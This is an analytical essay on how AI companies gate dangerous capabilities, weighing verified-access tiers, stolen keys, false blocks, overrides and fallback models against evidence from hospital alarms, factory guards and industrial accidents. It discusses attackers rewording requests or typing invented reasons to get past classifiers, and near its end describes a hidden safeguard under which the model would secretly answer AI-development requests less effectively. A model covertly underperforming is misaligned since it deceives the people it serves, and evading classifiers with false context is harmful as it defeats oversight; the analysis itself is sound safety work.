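These decisions affect competition between security firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools, in an industry where the advantage used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure. A firm that waits months for approval, even one with better staff, may lose clients to a firm approved earlier.

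Supporters can answer that a single strict threshold would block all these people anyway, so letting some of them through helps those users without making the rest worse off. Different limits also seem fairer than they first look, because Defense Access is open to individuals and covers much of defenders' daily work.

But looser limits for verified users can lead to stricter limits for everyone else. Suppose unknown accounts send 10,000 requests for exploit code, of which 100 are dangerous. If the senders of 9,000 of the harmless requests join a verification programme, 900 harmless and 100 dangerous requests remain. The chance that a remaining request is dangerous has risen from 1% to 10%, and it rises further as more honest professionals join. The threshold rule now supports a stricter limit for everyone who couldn't or wouldn't verify. A company could decide not to tighten the general limits,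 but the calculation that justifies looser limits for verified users also favours tightening them.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

A verified account is valuable to a thief because the safeguards treat the thief as its owner. In the invented example, one dangerous request in a million came from the verified team. If thieves also sent one in every 100,000 requests from verified accounts, the base rate would be 11 times higher, and the *L* needed for a block would fall from 1,000 to about 90. The request for exploit code, with an *L* of 100, would then be blocked. A small amount of theft can therefore remove the reason for the looser threshold, even if the original vetting was perfect.

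This explains why both companies put so much effort into how approved users log in. The usual weak point is an API key, a string of characters that gives a program access to the model and works for anyone who copies it. Anthropic requires users with Defense Access to replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they won't be able to use long-lived keys. They will also need a login method that a fake website can't capture. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to own a physical security key and removes their access if they no longer have a qualifying one. In 2025, Anthropic was already paying outside firms to watch for markets in leaked keys from exempt organisations.

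None of these measures stops an employee who has permission to log in. Background checks can reveal a past conviction, but not a plan the person makes a year later. The limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people who could misuse the higher tiers, and organisations can add only members of the team named in their application. The bans that apply in every tier also limit what an insider can get, if the classifier detects the request.

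Anthropic judged in its 2025 report that misuse of exemptions was unlikely. It was reasoning about weapons projects, where it expected an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. That gives a reviewer time to notice a pattern and withdraw access. The company acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that require only a little guidance. Cybersecurity may have more of these threats, since an insider with Red Team Access who gets one working exploit can use it before anyone reads the conversation.

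## Whether frequent false alarms make people ignore or defeat protection

The four views first disagree on the factual question of whether people keep heeding a safeguard that is often wrong or start to ignore or disable it. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, factories and air traffic control, and it is more mixed than either side tends to admit.

### Prescription warnings

Many doctors prescribe through computerised physician order entry (CPOE), software that warns them about allergies, wrong doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. *Overriding drug safety alerts in CPOE* (van der Sijs, 2006) reviewed 17 papers on how doctors responded to these warnings, and nine of the papers gave numbers. Doctors overrode 49% to 96% of most kinds of warning, but only about a quarter of warnings about serious overdoses.

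These rates don't show that doctors overrode warnings because they saw so many. If the number of warnings were the cause, doctors who saw more should have overridden a larger share, but van der Sijs found no such pattern. In a Boston study of primary care, doctors saw 14 warnings per 100 prescriptions and overrode 94% of them. In a Montreal study, they saw 30 per 100 and overrode 55%. But there were few studies to compare, and they covered different kinds of warning.

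Changes within one hospital are better evidence. At a Boston teaching hospital, the share of allergy warnings that doctors overrode rose from about half to about three-quarters over five years. Alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them, could explain the rise. An increase in prescription renewals could also explain it. Doctors often override warnings when they renew a prescription because the patient has already taken the drug safely, and renewals may become more common as a system ages.

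*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies. Two of them cover intensive care at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, before and after it replaced its own software with a commercial system in 2015. The hospital had spent years tuning the old software to avoid useless warnings, and the number of warnings rose about fivefold with the new system.

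| Warning about | Overridden, 2009–2011 | Overridden, 2016–2017 | Overrides judged appropriate, 2009–2011 | Overrides judged appropriate, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% | 84% | 94% | 83% |
| Drug interaction | 56% | 92% | 84% | 82% |
| Kidney function | 74% | 97% | 27% | 88% |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 87% | 2% | 57% | 14% |

Three of the four override rates rose sharply, as critics of false alarms would predict. But doctors were still reading the warnings, even with so many of them. They followed nearly every warning about drugs unsuitable for older patients, possibly because those warnings were the most specific to the individual patient.

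Fatigue alone also does not easily explain the row on kidney function. Doctors overrode more of these warnings after the change, but their overrides were far more often right. About half of the overridden warnings now concerned electrolytes such as potassium. The old software had never given these warnings, and they rarely mattered. So overriding rose partly because doctors were correctly dismissing bad warnings. The comparison is rough, because the two studies reviewed different selections of warnings and the new system showed them at a later stage of prescribing.

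### When an override is right

Suppose a hospital's software issues 100 warnings, of which ten matter. Doctors who override only the 90 that don't matter lose no protection, while doctors who override 90 at random, including nine of the ten that matter, lose nearly all of it. The override rate is 90% in both cases, so it doesn't show how much protection was lost. The share of important warnings that people override would show this, but few studies report it.

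Doctors at a New York hospital described in the review by van der Sijs overrode 68% of all warnings about doses for patients with kidney disease, and 48% of the correct ones. More than a third of these warnings were false, so the doctors must have overridden nearly all of the false ones. They could therefore distinguish false warnings from correct ones, but they still overrode about half of the correct ones.

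Doctors can also be right to override a correct warning. The drug may be the only one that works, or the doctor may plan blood tests that would catch a problem early. By the same threshold rule, changing the prescription makes sense only if the expected harm of the first drug exceeds the loss from giving a second-best one. In another study in the same review, experts agreed with about 96% of doctors' decisions to override a valid warning.

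Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, analysed 157,483 warnings on about two million prescriptions. They judged 53% of overrides appropriate, but the share ranged from 92% for allergy warnings to 12% for warnings about kidney problems. Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016) examined more than 150,000 allergy warnings. Clinicians overrode 81% of the warnings in hospital and 77% of those in outpatient clinics, and independent reviewers approved more than 96% of these overrides.

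Reviewers don't agree, however, on which overrides are appropriate. For drug interactions, Nanji and colleagues accepted only 12% of overrides. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers the same three years, 2009 to 2011, and reports that reviewers accepted 68% of 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode most often. The gap is too large to come from the clinicians alone, and probably also reflects which warnings the software showed and how strictly the reviewers judged the overrides.

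Wrong overrides seem to hurt patients. In the later of the two intensive-care studies, possible or definite harm followed about 16 of every 100 inappropriate overrides that led to a patient getting the drug, against about three of every 100 appropriate ones. Nearly all of this was possible harm, which could have had another cause. Critics of false alarms need to show that useless warnings cause doctors to override some useful ones, even if most overrides are right, and they can't show that with an override rate. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a recent review, similarly treats overrides as clinician behavior that may or may not be a sign of fatigue, and advises managers to track reasons, response times and later harm as well.

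A warning that doctors nearly always override, usually correctly, can still be hard to switch off safely across a whole hospital, as van der Sijs found in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*. Doctors differed in which interactions they knew about, and only some wards routinely checked drug levels in the blood. A warning that wasted a specialist's time could be new information to a junior doctor.

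### Alarms at the bedside

Intensive-care monitors alert staff far more often than prescribing software does. Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five adult intensive-care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 were audible. That is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

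Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against patients' other readings and medical records, and found that 88.8% were false. Brushing one's teeth can set off an alarm for a stopped heart. Many true alarms also required no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded, so their counts make alarm fatigue plausible without showing that it occurred. As evidence of harm, they cite a patient who died at a well-known hospital after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. We can't estimate from one case how much more likely such a death becomes when the number of false alarms doubles.

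Recent research hasn't settled that either. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 software alerts per shift reported being less vigilant and overriding more alerts than nurses who received fewer than ten. The review warns against reading this as cause and effect, because the nurses rated themselves and those with more alerts may have had sicker patients and less time. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025) surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found that those who worked more than eight days a month were not significantly more fatigued by alarms than those who worked less. With so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a real difference, and days worked per month is a rough measure of how many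 false alarms a nurse hears.

According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, most people accept that more alarms mean more fatigue, but evidence for the size of the effect is lacking, and researchers haven't agreed on how to measure fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes overriding as a habit that false alerts can create. A doctor with that habit would dismiss a true alert without reading it, so making the text of the alert clearer wouldn't help.

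### Experiments on belief

In a laboratory, researchers can change the share of false alarms and keep everything else the same. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported in 1995 that people tended to match their response rate to the alarm's reliability. If 80% of alarms were true, people responded to about 80% of them.

Matching the share of alarms you respond to with the share that are true is a strange rule to follow. If 80% of alarms are true and people can't tell which, they will be right 80% of the time by responding to all of them, but only 68% of the time by responding to a random 80% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The rule also becomes dangerous as precision falls. At the 11% precision of the heart alarms in San Francisco, staff who followed it would attend to about one real emergency in nine. Nurses surely do much better than that, because they can look at the patient.

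Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task, similar to keeping an aircraft on course, while a cockpit display warned them about nearby traffic. When the researchers made the display more prone to false alerts, the students complied with it less and tracked better, because ignoring alerts left them more attention for tracking. This is a benefit as long as none of the ignored alerts was true.

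In another study from the same year, Wickens and Dixon pooled earlier experiments and estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid at all. This figure is often cited as a general limit. In experiments of this kind, reliability usually means the share of all the aid's judgements that are right, including the times when it correctly stays silent. When danger is rare, reliability is therefore a poor measure of how often the alarms are right. In the example of 10 million requests, the classifier was right about 99.95% of the time, far above the 70% limit, although only 0.2% of its blocks were correct.

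### Controllers who kept responding

The best evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from people doing their normal jobs. Air traffic controllers have software that alerts them when it predicts from radar that two aircraft will come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. For each alert, they determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, how long that took, and whether the aircraft ended up closer than the rules allow.

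Of the alerts, 47% were false. But at facilities with more false alerts, air traffic controllers were no more likely to ignore true alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft came too close to each other no more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert went off.

That last finding probably explains the others. Controllers are already watching the aircraft that the software monitors, so they can check an alert in a moment. A nurse in another room has to walk to the bedside to check one. Also, about half of the controllers' alerts were true, which makes checking worthwhile.

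Five facilities are a small sample, and they may have differed in traffic or staff experience. The result also may not hold where alerts are much less accurate. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers a system in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, 313 of which experts judged false. A controller there would see a false alert almost every day and a true one about twice a year, and would need unusual discipline to treat each alert as if it might be real.

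Together, the hospital and air-traffic studies suggest that false alarms do the most damage when few alarms are true and checking them takes effort. The studies do not support a single tolerable false-alarm rate for all alarms.

### Guards that get in the way

Factory workers often go beyond ignoring safeguards and disable them. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) reports a German survey of 940 people, most of them inspectors or safety specialists, who estimated how many protective devices on metalworking machines had been disabled. Their average estimates were 14% permanently disabled and 23% temporarily disabled. These figures are expert estimates rather than counts. Specialists employed by the factories gave a lower total, just under a third.

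Inspectors also examined 202 disabled devices in detail, typically switches that stop a machine when someone opens a door. The full report, available from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, lists 27 accidents and 13 near misses on these machines, though the disabled device was not always the cause. Disabling a device took about 12 minutes on average and seldom needed special tools. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's technicians had shown the workers how to do it.

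People rarely gave false alarms as a reason for disabling protective devices. In the larger survey, 43% of the reasons concerned time: faster work, pressure to perform or higher output. In the 202 cases, operators most often said that disabling the device sped up the job or let them see what the machine was doing. For 30% to 40% of the machines where someone had disabled a device for normal running or setup, operators had no safe way to do the job with the device working.

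The switch on such a door works as designed when it stops the machine whenever the door opens. But a worker who has to watch the cutting tool to align it sees each stop as needless. In this respect the guard is more like a classifier's safety margin than a broken sensor. People disabled it because it got in the way of their work, whether or not they believed in the danger. They also underrated the danger, giving it an average of 2.5 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 from inspectors.

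In more than two-thirds of the cases where workers disabled the device for a particular task, they left it off when the machine went back to automatic running. One operator in 20 didn't know that the machine had a disabled safeguard.

DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* describes a follow-up survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022. On average, respondents estimated that workers had disabled safeguards on 27% of machines, and on 40% in wood and metal processing. These figures can't show a trend because the first survey asked about devices rather than machines. The follow-up does give more reason to think that workers disable safeguards because they get in the way. In it, 45% of respondents said that workers often or permanently disabled movable guards, but only 15% said this of devices such as light barriers, which interfere less with the work.

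Where managers tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that guards were disabled on 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere. Tolerance may encourage workers to disable guards, or managers may stop objecting once it is common.

### One second in Tempe

False alarms can weaken protection before any user encounters one. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

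The car's sensors first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. It did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

Uber had designed the car not to brake for the next second, a pause it called "action suppression". The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber told the investigators that it had added the pause because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. But the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. She was looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show. An alert sounded when the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before the car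 hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Uber's worry was sensible, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, but the pause was still a bad trade-off. At the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared, one second of full braking slows a car by about 16 mph. Uber had also made the operator the main protection during that second without telling her she was needed.

The pause was one failure among several. Even after it ended, the software was not designed to brake hard if braking would only soften a collision. If the software had predicted the woman's path when it first detected her, the car could have slowed gently and avoided the emergency. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision. The first change is more instructive because it helped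 the system recognise danger, whereas the pause delayed its response.

### A block that nobody can ignore

An AI block takes effect whether or not the user trusts it, so override rates from hospitals are a poor guide to what blocked users will do. The machine guards are a closer comparison. Blocked users lose time to a device that is working as designed, and they look for a way round it. They can reword the request, try again or open another company's model, as the engineer who took a security flaw to GLM 5.3 did. Each of these takes much less than 12 minutes. But a disabled machine guard endangers whoever uses the machine next, whereas an AI safeguard stays in place for everyone else when an honest user leaves. The losses are the user's work, the company's revenue and any defensive work that goes undone.

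It is unclear how many people react this way. AI companies could count them from their logs, but Anthropic's published figures for the Fable models report the share of sessions with a fallback or the change in the number of blocks, not what users did next. Even a good count would be hard to interpret, because a user who rewords a request may be clarifying an innocent question, venting irritation or testing the classifier for weaknesses.

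False blocks could also reduce protection by making attackers harder to find. A company that monitors accounts would naturally treat repeated rewording after a block as a warning sign, but honest users reword blocked requests too. In the earlier example, 10 million requests produced about 5,000 false blocks and ten correct ones. If every attacker and a third of the blocked honest users reworded and tried again, about 1,670 honest users and ten attackers would show the same behaviour, so only 0.6% of the people who reworded would be attackers. With a tenth as many false blocks, the share would be nearly 6%. The one-in-three figure is invented, and a real investigator would look at more than rewording.

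The alarm studies apply most directly to the people whose job is to review flagged requests. If they saw every flag in this example, only one in 500 would be real, a far lower share than among the heart alarms in San Francisco. The air-traffic study suggests showing reviewers a larger share of real cases and giving them enough context to check each one quickly. A second classifier, which isn't subject to fatigue, can do much of the work of raising that share.

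Businesses that build products on a model, and the company that trains it, can also weaken a safeguard for all their users. Van der Sijs warned that a hospital might respond to constant overriding by switching off a whole group of warnings, including the useful ones. Similarly, a business whose customers complain about false blocks may be tempted to loosen the filter if its contract allows it.

An AI company under similar pressure can do what Uber did and make its classifier wait for more evidence. Waiting usually does much less harm in text than on a road, where the car in Tempe covered about 19 metres during its one-second delay. Anthropic adds a short delay by averaging its probe's scores, but a few extra words seldom help an attacker much.

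## How overrides are designed, and what happened when they were used

The second dispute is whether people can override a block without the safeguard losing its value. A good override releases most of the harmless cases that were blocked and few of the dangerous ones. In the example of 10 million requests, the classifier blocked about 5,000 harmless requests and ten dangerous ones. An override that released 90% of both would clear about 4,500 false blocks but let nine dangerous requests through. One that released 90% of the harmless requests and 10% of the dangerous ones would clear as many false blocks but let one dangerous request through. Requiring a password, a written reason or a supervisor's signature is therefore worthwhile only if it holds back dangerous cases more often than harmless ones.

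Most dangerous overrides in industrial plants and hospitals are honest mistakes, so a pause or a check by a second person can prevent some of them. An "Are you sure?" prompt does not stop someone who intends harm.

### Seven choices

| Choice | Loose version | Strict version |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override | Anyone at the controls | One named person, or nobody |
| What they have to provide | A click | A written reason, or a second person's agreement |
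| How long it lasts | Until someone remembers to end it | One case, or a fixed time |
| What protects people meanwhile | Nothing | A substitute, such as a person watching a gauge |
| What the system records | Nothing | Who did it, when, why and what happened next |
| Who reads the record | Nobody | Someone outside the team, by a set date |
| What happens if nobody answers | The work goes ahead | The work stays stopped |

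These choices depend on each other. A log does little good if nobody reads it. The choice in the last row can also undo those in the first two. If work goes ahead unless a supervisor objects within ten minutes, it will go ahead unreviewed while the supervisor is in a meeting.

### Bypass rules for process plants

IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, covers most of these choices. Elliott, in *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a white paper from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, quotes the relevant clauses from the second edition:

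- A plant may keep running with a bypassed safety device only if a hazard analysis has found that other measures reduce the risk enough.
- Operators need instructions on what to do before and during the bypass and before ending it, and on the longest time it may last.
- Locks or passwords, together with "effective management controls", have to prevent unauthorised use.
- The operator's display has to show critical information about the state of the protection, which may include a notice of the bypass.
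- Designers should minimise the need for a bypass while a hazard is present.

Notes to the standard also suggest that the system could enforce time limits and cap the number of bypasses active at once. The quoted clauses leave each plant to decide who approves a bypass and who checks the record afterwards.

The time limit on a bypass matters most for the most reliable safety systems. A probability of failure on demand of 0.01 amounts to about 88 hours a year without protection, so another 88 hours of bypass would double it. The two-out-of-three arrangement in the earlier example had a probability of 0.0004, or about 3.5 hours a year. A single 24-hour bypass would add 0.0027, nearly seven times the original figure. If an operator watched the pressure during those 24 hours and missed one emergency in ten, the bypass would add 0.00027. These calculations assume that emergencies are no more likely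 during a bypass than at other times, which may be too optimistic for a startup or a repair.

Many plants still use key switches for bypasses. Elliott complains that anybody can turn one, that staff can easily bypass the wrong device, and that the switch leaves no record of who turned it. Schneider Electric sells software that replaces them, so the complaint also promotes its product, but bypassing the wrong equipment is a real danger.

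### The wrong reactor in Illiopolis

On 23 April 2004, an explosion at the Formosa Plastics factory in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers and seriously injured three. The factory made PVC plastic by heating vinyl chloride, which is highly flammable, under pressure in large reactors. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Vinyl Chloride Monomer Explosion* (2007), concludes that a worker cleaning one reactor probably opened another that was full.

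The worker had washed out the empty reactor from the upper floor and then gone downstairs to drain the water. The reactors stood in similar groups of four, and the worker apparently turned to the wrong group. The drain valve opened, but the valve at the bottom of the reactor did not, because an interlock held it shut while the reactor was under pressure. The worker then overrode the interlock by attaching an air hose, a procedure meant only for emergencies. Vinyl chloride sprayed onto the floor, and its vapour filled the area and exploded.

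The interlock had correctly detected the danger, but the worker overrode it after mistaking the reactor for a different one. Requiring a reason would probably not have helped, because the worker could have honestly answered "draining wash water." A call to the operator upstairs, who had the reactor's controls and gauges, could have revealed the mistake. But the lower floor had no gauges or warning lights showing what a reactor was doing, and workers there had no radios or intercoms.

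The companies that owned the factory had several warnings. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Issues Final Report and Safety Video on Formosa Plastics Explosion* (2007) lists them:

- In 1992, a hazard review for the previous owner, Borden Chemical, recommended safeguards that nobody installed. They included changes to the override to make misuse less likely.
- In 1999, another Borden review recognised that opening the valve could cause a massive release but judged the interlock sufficient.
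- In 2003, an operator at Formosa's factory in Baton Rouge opened the wrong reactor and released 8,000 pounds of vinyl chloride.
- In February 2004, an operator in Illiopolis bypassed one of these interlocks and released a significant amount. Formosa decided that the interlock needed more controls but had not added them when the explosion happened two months later.

People reviewed earlier misuse of the override and reached the right conclusion, but were too slow to act on it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted Formosa's reliance on a written procedure among the root causes and said that locks on the interlock system could have prevented the release. A lock would delay the response to a real emergency, because somebody has to fetch the key. But a worker who has to ask for a key will probably have to say which reactor it is for, which gives someone else a chance to notice the error.

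### Giving people less reason to disable a guard

The plant in Illiopolis had provided the override, but many of the German factory workers described earlier disabled guards because they had no safe, approved way to do the job with the guard working. ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks on machine guards, addresses this problem by requiring designers to minimise both people's motivation and their opportunity to defeat an interlock, according to Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*.

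One way is to provide another mode of operation. ISO (2007) noted in an amendment to an earlier edition that alternative modes can remove the temptation to defeat a guard. For example, a lathe might have a setup mode in which it turns slowly with the door open, but only while the worker holds down a button. The worker can see the cutting tool and is still much safer than when running the lathe at full speed with the door switch disabled.

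If workers still have a motive to defeat a guard, IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, advises designers to ensure that defeating it takes significant time or materials and is easier to detect. A control system can compare the guard's position with the stage the work has reached. If a worker must have opened the door to load a new part but the switch still indicates that it is closed, someone has probably tampered with the switch.

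DGUV's *Prevent the defeating of safeguards* goes further and says that a machine is unsafe if it gives people a strong incentive to defeat its guards, and that companies must not operate it. This makes the manufacturer and the employer responsible for a guard that stops people doing their jobs, instead of leaving the blame with the worker who disabled it. DGUV's research institute offers a web application that estimates the incentive to defeat a machine's guards.

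Fallback to a weaker AI model is like a setup mode in that the user can continue most of the work without access to the most dangerous capability. The fallback removes the motive to bypass the safeguard only if the weaker model is good enough for the task.

### Soft and hard limits in hospitals

Infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, often combine soft and hard stops. The hospital loads the pump with a list of drugs and sets dose limits for each one. If a nurse enters a dose above the soft limit, the pump gives a warning and the nurse can confirm the dose. If the dose is above the hard limit, the pump won't run until the nurse enters a lower one.

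A soft limit suits doses that are unusual but sometimes right, while a hard limit suits doses that are almost certainly typing errors, such as 50 instead of 5.0. By the threshold rule, a hard limit makes sense when refusing the few patients who need the higher dose does less harm than letting the errors through. Many pumps also let a nurse run an infusion without choosing a drug from the list, which removes the limits. A hard limit that often blocks doses staff want to give may therefore lead them to use this less protected mode.

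Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop meant to prevent doctors from prescribing warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin stops blood from clotting, and the antibiotic can make its effect dangerously strong. Clinicians who met the stop gave up the combination far more often than those who did not, but the researchers ended the trial early. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reports that the stop caused clinically important delays for four patients who needed immediate treatment.

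The trial can't show whether the stop did more harm than good, since nobody can identify a patient who avoided a serious bleed because a doctor chose a different antibiotic. Doctors did identify four patients whose treatment was delayed, which shows that some patients whose orders were blocked needed the drugs immediately. A hard stop in a case like this should include a quick way to get an exception. Without one, doctors should be able to override the stop themselves.

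*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Most of the studies that measured patients' health also found a benefit. One exception was an alert that encouraged shorter courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical-site infections rose after it was introduced. The doctors may have simply followed the alert. If so, and if its advice was wrong, the option to override it would not have protected patients.

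Powers and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of hard stops and found similarly mixed results. Hard stops often improved care, but some delayed treatment or led staff to find workarounds.

A hospital can also make an override slower without forbidding it, by requiring a password. Typing a password takes more deliberate effort than clicking, but a doctor who knows it can still override the alert in an emergency. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015) studied such a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*.

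### Breaking the glass

Hospitals want to keep staff out of medical records they have no reason to read, but an emergency doctor may need a stranger's record within seconds. Many records systems therefore offer "break the glass" access. The system warns the doctor that the record is restricted, asks for a reason, and opens the record at once. It also logs the access so that someone can check later whether the reason was genuine.

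Nearly all the protection comes after the override, which can work because the hospital knows who the doctor is and can discipline or dismiss anyone who misuses the access. Reading a neighbour's record does real harm, but usually much less than a patient dying while a doctor waits for permission. Punishing someone afterwards is a poor substitute for prevention when the feared harm is an epidemic.

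### The drug cabinet at Vanderbilt

In December 2017, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville went to get Versed, a sedative, for a patient who was due for a scan. The drug was in an electronic cabinet that normally showed only the drugs ordered for that patient. The nurse typed "VE" and found nothing, because the cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. The nurse then used the override, which gave access to a much wider range of drugs, typed "VE" again and took the first match. It was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing, and the patient died.

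The nurse also missed other warnings, including one on the vial. In 2022, a jury convicted the nurse of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge imposed three years' probation.

Drug cabinets have an override because a patient in an emergency may not be able to wait for the usual checks. But this override was much broader than necessary, and gave a nurse who wanted one sedative access to a drug that can kill within minutes. The nurse said that staff used the override every day, so using it did not feel like a warning.

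Small changes could have prevented this error. Requiring a third letter would have distinguished Versed from vecuronium. The cabinet could also have required a second nurse to agree before it released a paralysing drug. Either change would still let a nurse get a sedative quickly, so it would stop the dangerous override while hindering very few useful ones.

### What a blocked AI user can do

Claude Fable's apps give ordinary users no override. When a request is flagged, the apps switch it to an Opus model and label the answer with that model's name.

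Users can turn this automatic switching off. According to Anthropic, a flagged request then pauses the conversation until the user edits the message or chooses a weaker model. The safeguard is just as strict, but the user can reword an ambiguous sentence before settling for a weaker answer. That may suit users who care more about quality than speed, but it is a nuisance when someone leaves a long task running and comes back to find it paused.

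Some requests get no fallback. If a user tries to extract Fable's hidden reasoning, the app blocks the request. The Opus model has its own safeguards and may block a request that Fable has passed to it.

Users can report a false block through a feedback form. Anthropic says these reports help it narrow the safeguards, so a report may help future users, but the sender doesn't get a decision on the blocked request. A biologist with a deadline needs someone like the pharmacist or supervisor who can approve an exception the same day.

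Developers who build on the models get more control and a better record. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, they can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three themselves. A refusal usually includes a category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and with Anthropic's built-in fallback the response also lists each model that was tried. Developers can use these records to check, for example, whether one badly worded instruction is causing most of a product's blocks.

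However, a false block can also affect later requests. After a fallback, Anthropic's system records which model answered and, for about an hour, normally sends later requests in that conversation straight to that model. This avoids paying for refusals that would probably recur, but one mistaken flag can leave the user without Fable for an hour. If the fallback model is too busy to answer, the developer gets the refusal instead.

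Anthropic also charges for some refusals, which makes large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards more expensive. In principle, this separates attackers from honest users well, because someone who tries thousands of wordings pays thousands of times, while someone who has one question wrongly blocked pays once. The charge is fair only if false blocks are rare. Anthropic charges in categories where it has measured few false positives, including biology, and doesn't charge for cyber refusals that arrive before any output.

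OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company may withdraw access to its specialised cybersecurity models for seven days if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Customers can give each of their users an identifier, which lets OpenAI suspend one person after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access. A customer who believes the decision is wrong can ask support to restore access before the seven days are up.

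Unlike a block on a single request, a suspension makes repeated attempts harder. But it makes a false positive far more damaging, especially if one employee's harmless tests stop everyone else's work. By the threshold rule, a week-long suspension needs much stronger evidence than a single refusal.

### A reason that anyone can type

Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* advises blocked users to rephrase the question or add context about their legitimate use. It also suggests explaining what any encoded data is for, because encoded data can look like an attempt to hide something.

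An attacker can follow the same advice. Suppose that 60% of honest users add an explanation after a block, but only 20% of attackers do. By the earlier odds formula, an explanation then cuts the odds of danger to a third of what they were. Once attackers learn that explanations work, nearly all of them will add one. If 95% do so while honest users stay at 60%, an explanation raises the odds of danger by more than half. These figures are invented, but a shift in this direction is hard to avoid, because writing an excuse takes an attacker little effort and another AI model can make it sound convincing.

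The reason someone gives for an override is more reliable if it can be checked. A hospital can find out whether a doctor was treating the patient whose record they opened, and an AI company can ask a verified tester for proof that the client agreed to the test. A reason is also more reliable if the person giving it has more to lose by lying. A doctor could be fired for inventing one, whereas an anonymous user would at most lose an account.

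Even a reason that nobody can check may be useful if it narrows the answer. Someone who asks about a poison and says they are treating a patient can get information about symptoms and antidotes. That answer is safe even if they are lying, because it explains how to recognize and treat poisoning. This doesn't work for a penetration tester who needs a working exploit, since an attacker wants the same thing.

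When a user gives a reason the system can't check, it can help an honest user clarify an ambiguous request, and designers can use it to identify mistaken blocks. It shouldn't be enough on its own to unlock an answer that would be dangerous if misused.

### The safeguard that users couldn't see

When Fable 5 was released in June 2026, it had a hidden safeguard on AI development work that gave users none of these options. According to the original description, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable would answer the request itself, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by changing the prompt or using "steering vectors", which alter a model's internal activity as it writes.

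Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. It also defended secrecy on security grounds, saying in a statement included in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) that people can probe visible safeguards, so they have to be robust, which takes time. This argument has some force, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try a different wording, while one who gets a poor answer may conclude that the model isn't very good.

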